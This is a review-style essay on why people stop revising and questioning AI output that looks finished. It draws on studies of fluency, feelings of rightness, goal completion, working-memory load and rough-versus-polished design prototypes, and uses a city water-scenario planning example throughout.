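# Why people stop revising and questioning AI output that looks finished

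## What does it mean to stop thinking because an output looks finished?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce plans, reports and lists of ideas in seconds. The text is fluent and often laid out like a completed document, whether or not the thinking in it is good. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and education have begun to ask whether this finished look leads people to stop revising and questioning text they would have kept working on if it had looked rough. The question matters most in open-ended work such as planning and brainstorming, where there is no answer key to check the result against.

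Suppose a city's planning team asks a model for four scenarios for the city's water supply in 2045. A minute later the team has a 3,000-word report with four titled scenarios (the first is "Dry and Crowded"), a few paragraphs on each, and a summary table. One planner notices that the model has misspelt a reservoir's name and put a treatment works in the wrong suburb. She corrects both errors and circulates the report to the department heads.

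The team changed some wording but left the structure alone. The model had built its four futures from two uncertainties, how far the climate dries out the catchment and how fast the population grows, and nobody asked why it should be those two.

Most of the work in scenario planning is choosing which uncertainties to explore. The method prepares an organisation for several plausible futures instead of a single forecast. The Water Utility Climate Alliance's *Decision Support Planning Methods* (2010) describes a version for utilities in which a group lists the forces that bear on its question and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. The group takes two possible outcomes for each of the top two forces and combines them to get four futures. It then writes a story of how each future could come about and looks for projects that would be useful in most of them. A third uncertainty would double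 the set to eight futures and a fourth to sixteen, so groups usually stop at two, and the scenarios leave out whatever those two fail to capture.

Other planners have built their scenarios on different factors. The example grid in the white paper crosses the climate's effect on supply with customers' willingness to pay. Deloitte, the consultancy, based its four futures for American water in 2040 on governance and customer engagement, neither of which appears in the city's report. The Water Utility Climate Alliance also describes a future in which a city in dry country fixes its boundary and builds upward. Water use falls at first, as housing replaces gardens, but past some density it rises again and the city needs new supply. The team's grid would hide this future because the only aspect of growth it includes is speed.

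Scenario planning is valuable partly because of how it changes the people who take part. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way for decision-makers to update their mental models and bring their assumptions into the open. It also reports a concern, from a study of large Australian companies, that firms that rely on outside consultants for their climate scenarios may lose the chance to learn from them. A team that takes its scenarios from an AI model is in much the same position. Some of the standards for a good scenario also depend on the reader. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) explains that a scenario should be relevant to the organisation's own concerns and challenge what it expects to happen, and nobody can tell from a summary table whether a scenario meets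 either standard.

### Revising, questioning and disengaging

Deliberation means weighing reasons and alternatives before deciding. It takes two forms that are easy to confuse. Revising means changing the output, either by hand or by prompting the model. Questioning means testing its facts, reasoning, assumptions or omissions, whether or not anything changes afterwards. The planner who fixed the reservoir's name revised the output. If she had phoned a hydrologist to check the rainfall figures and learned that they were sound, she would have questioned them without revising them.

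A revision can change only an argument's wording, or it can go deeper and change the role its claims play (Wang, 2026, *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*). For example, a writer can move a sentence without rewording it so that it answers a different objection. The water team changed only the wording of their argument.

Cognitive disengagement is a drop in the mental effort a person gives to a task while they remain responsible for its result. If the city had formally passed the whole job to another agency, the planners could reasonably stop thinking about it, but their names are still on the report, so they remain responsible.

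A finality cue is any feature of an output or interface that suggests the work is done. There are at least six kinds, and the evidence that they influence people is much stronger for some than for others.

Fluent prose is the most familiar sign that an output is finished. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited scientific abstracts felt more confident in their edits when an AI had written the original, and how readable they found the abstract accounted for most of the difference. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers judged texts about artificial sweeteners more credible and more convincing after AI systems had passed the texts along about a hundred times, whether the original was cautious or assertive.

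Headings, bold type and summary tables can also make an output look finished. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4 ranked an answer below a rival, then ranked the same answer above it once it had bold type or lists. Because the judge was a model, these examples are weak evidence of how people respond to formatting.

Some chat products open long outputs in a document pane beside the conversation. These outputs are called artifacts, and they are self-contained products such as documents, programs or interactive tools. In *Polished Artifacts, Fragile Engagement?*, Cress and Kimmerle (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that artifacts that look more like final products than drafts may give people a sense of "epistemic closure", the feeling that there is nothing left to work out.

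When software displays a message such as "Your report is ready", it has finished generating text, but a reader may take the message to mean that the report needs no more work.

Delivery all at once is harder to define because it can mean two things. *Procedural Collapse* (Kim and Mei, 2026) describes step-by-step writing being replaced by one complete draft that the writer must judge all at once, such as a whole essay arriving where an outline might have come first. Delivery all at once can also mean that text appears on screen instantly, which may even make readers more critical. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers. Sometimes the site showed a stored answer immediately, and sometimes visitors watched the same text appear as the model wrote it. Across 265 texts, an answer won 57% of its decisive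 votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version incomplete.

The last kind of cue is an earlier exchange that suggests the model understood the request. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences. These people felt better understood and accepted 60% of responses as delivered, compared with 46% in the other group. But the questions also made the answers fit their preferences better, and the experiment could not separate this effect from the effect of being asked.

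### Neighbouring ideas, and when stopping is fine

Cognitive offloading, one of three older terms for related ideas, means handing mental work to a tool to save effort. It is a decision, and often a good one, but Kim and Mei point out that a writer can fully intend to check a draft and still lose their train of thought halfway through.

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable, so whether someone has overrelied depends on how good the output was. If the water report was excellent, the team disengaged without overrelying.

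Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely as it builds a record of being right. A finality cue, by contrast, could affect someone on their first day with a chatbot. The clarifying-question experiment gives some reason to treat trust and checking separately. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered questions felt less need to double-check, but their ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ detectably from the other group's.

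Stopping can be reasonable, since every piece of work has to end somewhere. Wang describes a writer who asks a model to fix an overstated claim, understands the fix, checks it against her evidence and moves on. This makes sense if her goal is to finish the passage. Economists and psychologists call it satisficing, which means accepting a result once it is good enough. Wang argues that the writer can still lose something. While struggling with the claim herself, she was starting to see how several of her sources fitted together, and the adequate answer ended that struggle before it produced anything. She stopped because the answer was adequate, so a rough-looking answer could have had the same effect.

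The narrower problem is stopping because the output looks finished, whatever its quality. One way to check for this is to imagine the same content in a rougher form. Suppose the model had given the water team its four futures as scrappy notes, with no titles and no table. The finished look made the team stop only if they would have kept working when given the notes. Otherwise, they stopped for another reason. Perhaps an answer was available and writing their own no longer seemed worth an afternoon, or perhaps someone had checked the content and found it good.

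Many studies compare people who use a model with people who work alone. The people who use a model get an answer that is polished and sometimes good. If they think less, the comparison alone cannot show whether the cause was having an answer, its polish, or its quality.

### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe deliberation directly, so researchers count things related to it, and each count can be wrong. The clarifying-question experiment is useful because it used most of the common measures together.

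Review time is the simplest measure. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a response, while the others spent 81. The gap also appeared on responses without errors, so it did not come only from people lingering over mistakes. But a short review may reflect skill, since an experienced hydrologist might need only ten seconds to see that the water report rests on the wrong two uncertainties. It may also reflect familiarity, because people who have just answered questions about a topic can probably read about it faster. The researchers say they cannot fully separate quicker understanding from a weaker urge to check.

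Other studies measure how much of the model's text survives. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) measures AI reliance, the share of all submitted words that are unchanged AI text, and revision intensity, the number of words a person revised divided by the number of AI-written words they accepted. If the two place names account for ten words of the water report, revision intensity is 10 out of 3,000, or 0.3%, and AI reliance is 99.7%. Both figures would be the same even if the team had spent two days arguing over the driving uncertainties and concluded that the model had picked the right ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores measures of similarity between the model's text and the final version, which also don't show whether people questioned the text they kept.

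Follow-up requests seem closer to actual thought. People in the clarifying-question group wrote them on 40% of responses, compared with 54% in the other group. Some of that drop is good, since requests based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11%, presumably because the answers already suited people better.

A long conversation can also involve little thought. Holstein, Diener and Spitzer (2025), in *From Consumption to Collaboration*, describe users who pile up suggestions without working through any of them, as the water team could have done by asking for forty more scenarios. The paper proposes looking at whether users' questions build on earlier answers, whether they bring in their own knowledge, and whether they challenge the model's suggestions. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026), a study of 829 conversation threads between students and AI, supports the distinction. When students were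 creating learning resources, deeper engagement was associated with better final work, regardless of how often they moved from the chat back to the task.

Researchers who study large collections of chat logs also can't see whether people question an output outside the chat. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations by whether the user takes the output directly, asks to understand it, adapts it, criticises it or rejects it, with a separate label for cases that a transcript cannot settle. The water team's chat would count as direct use even if the department heads had harshly criticised the report in a meeting the next day.

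Unchanged acceptance means accepting an output with no edit and no further request. It is easy to count, but it includes people who rightly accept good answers. In the clarifying-question experiment, people accepted 76% of the correct responses after questions and 61% without, and it would be odd to treat the higher rate as worse. The measure would also miss the water team, because the team made an edit. A graded scale helps a little. In the survey in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), people report whether they made no edits, changed the wording, changed the structure or rewrote most of the text. The water team would fall under changed wording.

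The most direct test is to plant an error in an output and see whether people catch it. In the smart-lock task, one response recommended a lock with a two-week delivery time to someone who needed it installed within one week. People named the planted error in 30% of the flawed responses after clarifying questions and in 38% without them, a gap that could easily be chance. The results of such tests depend heavily on the error chosen. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues found that six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error, so the researchers dropped factual errors from the main study. It is also much easier to plant a wrong delivery time than a missing future, since reasonable people can disagree about whether that future belonged in the set.

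The remaining option is to ask people, but their answers may be unreliable. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites evidence that users overestimate how much they contributed to shaping a task's goals. Participants in the clarifying-question experiment may have overrated themselves too. Of the 180, 143 said that they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI, yet the two groups accepted 39% and 52% of the flawed responses without asking for any change. At the end, the researchers explained each planted error and asked whether people had noticed it. In 24% of the cases where people said yes, they had still kept the faulty paragraph. Either they misremembered noticing the error after hearing it explained, or they noticed it and left it in.

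## Why would a finished appearance end revision and questioning?

If some people in the clarifying-question experiment noticed a planted error and left it in, failing to see it can't explain why they stopped. There are at least four other possible explanations. A reader may judge that another look is not worth the time. Smooth text may make a reader feel that it is right and stop thinking about it. A document that looks complete may satisfy the goal that kept the person working. Or a whole draft may be too much to examine at once. All four explanations fit the water team, which fixed two place names and sent its report out, so choosing between them depends on where their predictions differ.

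### Another look may not be worth the time

The simplest explanation treats stopping as a bet. Let p be the chance that a draft contains a serious flaw, d the chance that one more review pass finds it, L the loss if everyone misses it, and c the cost of the pass. Another pass pays if

p × d × L > c

These invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose another pass through the water report takes an hour and has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one, and a missed flaw would create 40 hours of rework for the city. If p is the probability that the report has a serious flaw, the pass saves an average of 0.3 × 40 × p = 12p hours, so it is worth doing when p is above 1/12, or about 0.083.

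A draft's appearance may help a reader estimate p, the chance that it has a serious flaw. Suppose 30% of such reports have one. When people write them, 80% of the sound drafts look polished but only 10% of the flawed ones do, because a writer who is still working out the argument seldom has time to perfect the layout. Out of 100 drafts, 56 are sound and polished, and 3 are flawed and polished. The chance that a polished draft is flawed is therefore 3 in 59, or about 0.05. Another pass would take an hour and save 0.6 hours on average, so the reader is right to stop. If the draft had looked rough, p would have been 0.66, and the same pass would have saved almost eight hours on average.

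If a model wrote the report, and it polishes sound and flawed drafts alike, the polish is no evidence that the draft is sound, and p stays at 0.3. A pass takes one hour and saves 3.6 hours on average, so a reader who stops loses a net 2.6 hours. She stops out of a habit that served her well with human drafts. Stopping would make sense at these figures only if polish were nearly five times as common among sound drafts as among flawed ones.

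If every pass has the same independent chance of success, each one that finds nothing lowers p a little, to 0.23 after the first and 0.17 after the second, and p drops below the threshold only after the fifth. Five passes would take more than half a working day for a report that took a minute to produce, so a team might understandably balk even if they had seen the arithmetic.

Whether polish still indicates quality probably varies by task. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) compares three pieces of economic theory that its author produced with AI agents, and the one that looked most finished had been checked the least. The author treats this as a single demonstration that polish and quality can diverge, and three cases can't support a stronger conclusion.

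Better evidence comes from hiring, where economists think of good writing as a signal that employers can learn from because it takes effort to produce. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job posts, and the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from Freelancer.com to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

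The cover-letter result also suggests that people can learn to discount polish. The correlation dropped immediately, the drop was larger among experienced employers, and employers turned to work histories instead. But *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though generative AI is widely used. Feedback may explain the difference. An employer who makes many hires finds out which well-written applicants could do the work, while a planner whose scenarios describe 2045 will wait a long time to find out which of her polished reports was flawed.

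Stopping can also make sense for the reader but be bad for everyone else. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) formalize the checking rule for a worker who chooses how hard to verify an AI's output. The net benefit of checking is again the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the loss at stake, minus the effort of checking. They add that a worker who finds an error must spend time redoing the task and may still get it wrong, so catching an error saves less than the whole loss.

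Workers also base this calculation on their own stakes. In one of their numerical examples, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. A worker can therefore check too little from the institution's point of view without bias or misunderstanding. In the water case, if the planner herself would lose only 5 of the 40 hours to a missed flaw, another pass would save her 0.3 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.45 hours, and she would stop even if she knew that the polish meant nothing.

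*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers of papers who can ignore a result, trust it or verify it. Verifying is the best choice only when the chance that the result is right falls in a middle range, high enough to make checking worthwhile but low enough to make trust risky. This range shrinks as verification takes more effort, and beyond a certain point it disappears. A planning team with a deadline cannot ignore the report it asked for, so at that point it can only trust the report.

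This explanation is hard to test without knowing what readers believe. A reader who thinks polish still indicates care will stop early, and given that belief, she is following the rule correctly. A fair test would first use examples and feedback to teach people that a certain model polishes flawed and sound drafts equally, then confirm that they now put p at 0.3 for both polished and rough-looking drafts. If they still checked the polished version less, with the stakes and the effort of checking held equal, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

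### Smooth text may feel right

People do not usually work out p × d × L. Psychologists who study how people monitor their own thinking believe that people rely on feelings of certainty. Valerie Thompson proposed in 2009 that a first answer comes with a "feeling of rightness", which determines whether people think again.

In the standard experiment, people give the first answer that comes to mind, often against a deadline, and rate how right it feels. Then they can take as long as they like to reconsider. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) review this work in *Meta-Reasoning* and report that people with a strong feeling of rightness spend little time rethinking their answer and seldom change it, while those with a weak feeling think longer and change it more often.

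One of the main sources of the feeling that an answer is right is fluency, the ease with which the answer comes. Answers that come quickly feel right whether or not they are. In one experiment that Ackerman and Thompson describe, people judged someone else's solutions to anagrams, equations and word puzzles. They accepted a solution more often when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than after 150 or 300, regardless of whether it was correct.

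Their review also covers a stopping rule based on confidence, which Ackerman calls the Diminishing Criterion Model. People working on a problem stop when their confidence in their current answer reaches the level they require, and that level falls as time passes. Early on, they give only answers they feel sure of. Later they accept answers they are less sure of, sometimes with only 20% confidence, even when they could say they don't know.

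Under this model, a polished look can lead people to stop working on AI output early, even if they aren't lazy. If a finished look raises the planner's confidence at first glance, her confidence meets even the high standard she sets at the start, and she stops almost at once. With rough notes of the same content, her confidence starts below that standard, so she keeps working until her confidence rises or her standard drops far enough.

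This research may not fully apply to a 3,000-word report. Most of the experiments studied answers that people thought of themselves, to puzzles with one right solution. The effect of speed may not carry over either, since visitors to the French government site described earlier preferred answers that appeared gradually to answers that appeared at once, the opposite of what the millisecond experiment would suggest.

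The idea that a text's appearance matters has a separate history and has fared less well. Processing fluency is how easy something feels to read or take in. In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) proposed that difficulty in reading prompts analytic thought. Their best-known experiment used three problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but it costs five. Forty Princeton students took the test, half of them in a hard-to-read font. That half averaged 2.45 correct answers, against 1.90 for the rest.

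This effect has not held up, so it is not a good reason to expect clean, well-set text to suppress thought. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,300 people. The average score was 1.43 in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. They also traced the original result to one of the three problems, which only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font had solved. Half of another sample of 300 Princeton students solved it. If the normal-font group had done as well, the original difference would not have been statistically significant.

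Defenders of the effect suggested that hard-to-read fonts help only able people, because only they can use the extra thought. Meyer and colleagues found no sign of this among Yale students or people with high scores on an intelligence test. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) reports no benefit at any level of numerical skill. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, repeated the original paper's experiment on logical syllogisms and also failed to find the effect. Collins (2025) recounts this in *The study that just won't die*, a response to a recent business article that still recommended hard-to-read fonts for AI transcription tools.

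Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, argue that researchers had conflated how easily an answer comes to mind with how easily a person can read the problem. In their experiments, the ease of producing an answer reliably affected how right it felt, but the ease of reading the problem did not. Hard-to-read problems made people think longer in three of the four experiments that measured time, but the extra thought did not lead them to change more answers. Thompson and colleagues speculate that most people used the time to justify the answer they already had.

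A model's finished output mixes both kinds of ease. The headings and clean layout resemble a readable font, and the font experiments give little reason to expect much effect from them. The complete, well-put argument is more like an answer that comes to mind easily, for which the evidence is better. But the rough notes also contain a ready answer and might produce much the same feeling, in which case the effect people attribute to polish would come from having an answer available. The font experiments also compared normal text with text that was harder to read, so they did not test whether text that is easier to read than normal makes people think less.

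To test whether polish reduces questioning by making content feel right, researchers could show people the same content in polished and rough form, ask after a few seconds how right it feels, and then let them work on it. If polish reduces questioning without raising the early rating, the feeling of rightness does not explain the reduction. The explanation is also less likely if polish raises the rating but people question the polished version as much as the rough one.

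### The goal may feel complete

Another old idea is that people feel drawn to a task until they finish it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed in 1926 that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person fulfils it. Two studies he inspired tested the idea by interrupting people during small tasks. Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remembered the interrupted tasks better than the completed ones. Maria Ovsiankina reported in 1928 that people went back to interrupted tasks without being asked.

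On this view, the water team intended to have a set of scenarios. Four titled futures and a summary table look like a set of scenarios, so the tension ends, and with it the urge to keep working. The scrappy notes would have left the intention unfulfilled, even if they contained the same ideas.

The theory's claim about memory has weak support. Ghibellini and Meier (2025), in *Interruption, recall and resumption*, pooled the published experiments and found that people recalled interrupted and completed tasks about equally, with a ratio of 0.99 across 38 publications. Part of Zeigarnik's result came from calculating a ratio for each person and averaging the ratios, which exaggerates the effect. If one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four completed ones, and another recalls four and eight, their ratios are 2 and 0.5. The average is 1.25, an apparent 25% advantage for interrupted tasks,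 although together they recalled twelve of each kind.

The Ovsiankina effect, the tendency to resume interrupted tasks, seems more robust. Across 21 publications, people resumed these tasks 67% of the time. Ghibellini and Meier warn against treating this as an absolute figure because methods differed. Some experimenters left the room and watched, while others pushed a new task on people and recorded whether they resisted. Rates in individual publications ranged from 36% to 100%.

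Ghibellini and Meier compare the 67% rate of return to interrupted tasks with a chance rate of 50%, but it is not obvious that 50% is the right comparison. Explaining why a finished look stops people requires knowing how much less often they return to tasks that seem complete, and the 67% covers only interrupted tasks. Ghibellini and Meier also cite a 1986 study in which people stayed interested in puzzles after finishing them, so completion does not always end involvement.

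Their review contains a closer parallel to AI, although it concerns memory. In 1963 the psychologist Alan Baddeley gave people anagrams and showed them the solution if they had not found it within a minute. Ghibellini and Meier set this experiment apart from the others because seeing the solution ended a person's intention to solve the anagram, even though she had not solved it. Reading a model's report might end the intention to work on a problem in the same way. People in the experiment later recalled the solutions to unsolved anagrams almost twice as often as the solutions to solved ones, so they still remembered the problems, but the experiment did not measure whether they wanted to keep working.

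The tension theory also doesn't fully explain what the water team failed to do. An urge to complete something gives people a reason to revise it by filling its gaps, but much less reason to question it. If the model had left the fourth scenario blank, the team would probably have written it, and they could have done so without ever asking whether climate drying and population growth were the right two uncertainties.

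Arie Kruglanski's work on the "need for closure" is a better fit for why people stop questioning. He uses the term for the desire for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. In 1996, he and Donna Webster described two stages, in which people first "seize" on an early answer that settles the matter and then "freeze" on it, resisting attempts to reopen it. The need varies from person to person and with circumstances. Time pressure strengthens it, and having to justify a judgement to others tends to weaken it. A tidy set of four futures is easy to seize on, particularly for a team that is uncomfortable with how open-ended 2045 is. But the theory does not by itself explain why polish would matter, since a rough answer can be just as definite as a polished one.

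These ideas can be tested in different ways. To test the tension theory, experimenters could give people identical text, marked either as complete or as the first part of an unfinished job. If people returned to both equally often, there would be no difference for the theory to explain. If need for closure is the cause, people should question polished versions less than rough ones, and this gap should be widest among those who score high on Kruglanski and Webster's questionnaire and should grow under time pressure. If neither happens, a wish for closure does not explain the effect of a finished look.

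### A whole draft may be too much to check at once

The explanations so far concern whether people want or decide to keep revising and questioning. Kim and Mei propose that people who do want to continue may still fail because of procedural collapse.

One explanation starts from research on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time. A writer working without AI sketches a structure, drafts a paragraph, notices that it does not fit, revises and steps back. Studies of writing going back to the 1980s suggest that people move between planning, drafting and reviewing partly because they cannot attend to every level of a text at once.

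When a model writes the draft, the planner who opens the water report has to judge its choice of uncertainties, the logic of each future, the facts, the wording and the fit with her request in one sitting rather than in sequence. A draft by someone else may need more scrutiny than her own, since it can contain choices she would never have made. Kim and Mei argue that when the load exceeds her working memory, she still checks the draft, but less well, and her attention narrows to what is easiest to check, whether the draft looks complete. On this account, the planner's two corrections reflect overload, because misspelt names are easier to notice than a missing uncertainty.

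If this theory is right, people should engage less as the demands on their working memory rise, whatever their motivation or intentions. Others can test this prediction, and it separates the theory from cognitive offloading, in which a good enough reason to think should persuade a person to do so.

The paper is a three-page argument with no experiment. Its weakest step is probably the claim that a reader given a whole draft has to attend to every level at once. An editor can go through a manuscript for structure and then again for facts, and the planner could have done the same with her report. The theory therefore holds only if people don't break the job up themselves. That may well be true of students, whom Kim and Mei mostly have in mind, and less true of people who review documents for a living.

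"Whatever the motivation" is also a strong claim. A motivated reader can take notes or draw the structure on a whiteboard, which leaves her less to hold in her head. Motivation might therefore protect engagement by lowering the load on working memory. Kim and Mei could reply that the load is still what matters and that the notes have changed it, but this would make the theory harder to refute.

Polish also matters less here than it first seems to, because a complete draft in rough prose would be just as hard to hold in memory, perhaps harder. The finished look affects where an overloaded reader directs her attention. She finds no errors on the surface of a polished draft and concludes that she has checked it, whereas with a rough one she may spend her effort on spelling and still not notice that the draft leaves out the future.

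A good experiment would vary memory load and motivation separately. Half the participants might keep a string of digits in mind while reviewing a report, and half of each group might earn a substantial bonus for finding problems in the report's reasoning. Kim and Mei would be wrong about motivation if the bonus restored deep questioning among people under heavy load, and wrong about memory if the digits made no difference to anyone.

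### What the explanations predict

The accounts predict different results when experimenters change what people stand to gain from checking, how long the output is, or whether it arrives in stages.

| Explanation | Higher rewards for accuracy | Longer output | The same text in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of checking | More checking | Less checking per page, unless flaws multiply with length | More checking only if each piece is cheaper or easier to check |
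| Feeling of rightness | More checking of parts that feel doubtful, little change elsewhere | Little change if the text stays easy to read | Little change if each stage is polished |
| Completed goal or need for closure | Depends on whether the reward is for the result or for taking part | Little change if the output looks complete | People continue until the last stage |
| Procedural collapse | More effort, but no deeper questioning under heavy load | Less questioning of structure and reasoning | More questioning, even with the same polish |

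Rewards offer the clearest way to distinguish the value of checking from procedural collapse, because a larger L should always increase checking under the first explanation, but not under the second once the reader is overloaded. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that paying people for accuracy made them follow wrong AI advice less, though they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. This partly fits the value of checking, but it doesn't test Kim and Mei's claim, because the task was to answer short questions about films, which puts little strain on memory.

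Under the tension theory, being paid may weaken the pull to return to an unfinished task. Ghibellini and Meier describe a 1982 experiment in which people who expected payment were less likely to go back to an interrupted jigsaw puzzle. The payment was for taking part, and the experimenters thought it had replaced the goal of finishing the puzzle with the goal of taking part. A planner whose job is to deliver a report by Friday may be in a similar position. A bonus for finding flaws would give her a different goal, so the 1982 result does not show that it would backfire.

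Both the value of checking and procedural collapse can lead to less questioning of long outputs, so length is a poor way to tell them apart. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how length affects a reviewer who can check only five randomly chosen claims in a text with two false ones. She has a 78% chance of catching at least one false claim if the text has 10 claims, but a 12% chance if it has 80. Their simulations with claims from two fact-checking datasets gave nearly the same figures, which is expected because a computer drew the samples and every check was perfect.

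With p at 0.3 and L at 40 hours as before, the fall in d cuts the expected saving in the stopping rule from about 9.4 hours to about 1.4. At around 120 claims, a five-claim check that takes an hour is no longer worth making. A clean check is also weaker evidence that the text is sound. If half of all such texts are sound, passing the check raises the probability that a text is sound to 82% for the short text but only 53% for the long one. To be 80% sure, the reviewer would have to check 5 of the short text's 10 claims but 40 of the long text's 80.

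All this assumes that a longer text has no more errors than a short one. When Bańka and Chudziak kept false claims at one in five as the text grew, a clean check on the longest text still left the reviewer 76% sure. Length makes checking unrewarding only when the added claims are sound but unimportant. So a person who gives up on a long report may be overloaded, or may have correctly sensed that an hour's checking would turn up very little. An experimenter would have to raise the reward for checking and see whether the person goes back to the report's reasoning to tell which.

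The explanations differ most in what they predict when output arrives in stages, provided that each stage is as polished as the whole. Suppose the model had first given the water team only a neatly drawn grid, with climate drying on one axis and population growth on the other. If a feeling of rightness had stopped them, the grid should stop them too. If they had been waiting for the job to feel complete, they would carry on, but probably by asking for the four stories. Kim and Mei's theory implies that the team would now be more likely to ask why the grid uses those two uncertainties, since there is little else on the page to attend to. They would also be more likely to ask this if people weigh whether checking is worth the effort, because looking over a grid takes five minutes and a wrong axis is much easier to spot there than in 3,000 words. An experimenter could separate these last two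 explanations by giving people the whole report with the grid on its first page and paying them well to question it. If they then did so as readily as people who had seen only the grid, the effort of checking would be the better explanation.

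## Does the finished look itself cause people to revise less?

The best evidence that a finished look alone makes people revise less comes from studies of drawings. When researchers present the same web form more neatly, people change it less. Experiments with language models have been less direct. In some, the content changed along with the cue under study, and in one, people had no chance to revise.

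### Rough and polished drawings

Designers suspected long before chatbots that polish affects the criticism they get. *Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation* (Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues, 2008) recounts an experience that the designer Y. Y. Wong wrote about in 1992. When she showed colleagues and clients a working prototype on a computer, they commented on its colours and fonts. She wanted their views on the overall design, so she began turning her prototypes into paper sketches.

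Yeung and colleagues tested this idea with five web forms for collecting personal details. Each form had 58 elements, such as labels and text boxes, and 22 deliberate design errors. The researchers used software to produce every form at four levels of finish. The roughest kept the hand-drawn lines and handwriting. The other three had straighter lines, better alignment and more formal lettering, and the most finished one used Times New Roman and looked like a real web page. Thirty students each reviewed one hand-drawn form on paper and four forms on a tablet, one at each level of finish. They had up to 12 minutes per form to make any changes that would make it work better.

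The neater the form, the fewer changes the students made. They also corrected fewer of the planted errors, so rough forms needing more tidying cannot fully explain the drop. On the tablet, they corrected significantly fewer errors in the fully polished form than in the hand-drawn one, but the differences between neighbouring levels of polish were too small to be sure of. Even so, 17 of the 30 students ranked the neatest form as their favourite, and 20 ranked the hand-drawn tablet version last.

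This design nearly holds quality constant, because every form appeared at every level of finish with the same number of errors. Some of the five forms may still have been easier to improve than others. A bigger worry is that each student saw all the levels and might have guessed that the rough forms were supposed to need more work.

The experiment also counted changes, which measures revising but only indirectly measures questioning. The students edited with a stylus, so their additions to the polished form were presumably handwritten next to neat type. A student could have noticed an error and left it alone because a handwritten correction would have spoiled the look of the page.

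The choice of tool mattered too. When the finish was equally rough, students corrected an average of 2.37 more planted errors on paper than on the tablet. This makes an older and often similar-sounding result harder to interpret. In *INTERACTING with Sketched Interface Designs* (2004), Plimmer and Apperley asked six small groups of programming students to review one interface as a sketch and another as a formal diagram. The groups made an average of 8.67 changes to the sketches and 6.5 to the diagrams. (The confidence interval in the paper, 1.03 to 4.96, is centred on a difference of about 3, which does not match these averages, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

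Some of the missed changes were substantial. The form for a book catalogue needed a control that let users pick either hardback or paperback, and the credit card form needed the same kind of control for the applicant's gender. All six groups got this right on the sketch. On the formal diagram, four groups did, one left the design unchanged, and one used checkboxes, which would let a book be both hardback and paperback.

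But the students edited the sketches in a sketching program and the diagrams in Visual Basic, where they spent a lot of effort lining up boxes. The Visual Basic sessions took 4.4 minutes longer on average, even though the students already knew Visual Basic and had only just learned the sketching program. Only one group made as many changes to the diagram as to the sketch, and that group had redrawn the diagram by hand before editing it. The rough look may have made students more willing to change things, or a pen may be a better tool for thinking about a layout.

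The evidence for Wong's claim that rough work attracts deeper criticism is weaker than the evidence that it attracts more changes. In *Sketchy Rendering for Information Visualization*, Wood, Isenberg and colleagues (2012) wrote software that redraws an ordinary chart with wobbly, hand-drawn-looking lines. They asked 52 people to mark up charts in one style or the other. The two groups made about the same number of annotations, with medians of 7 for the sketchy charts and 6 for the normal ones.

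In the last task, people had to criticise a badly designed network diagram. Those who saw the sketchy version were more likely to suggest how to restructure it (42%) than those who saw the normal version (25%). The groups were about equally likely to point out other faults, such as an incorrect legend. This is what Wong would have predicted, but the percentages work out to roughly 10 people out of 24 and 7 out of 28, a gap that could easily be chance.

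A rough look may work by drawing attention to the rough part. In a different task, people annotated two side-by-side pie charts to persuade a friend to support an environmental cause. When both charts looked normal, each received just under half of the annotations. When only the right-hand chart looked like a sketch, it received 54% and the other received 26%. But the sketched chart may have drawn attention only because it was unusual, and people were annotating to argue for a cause, not to criticize the charts.

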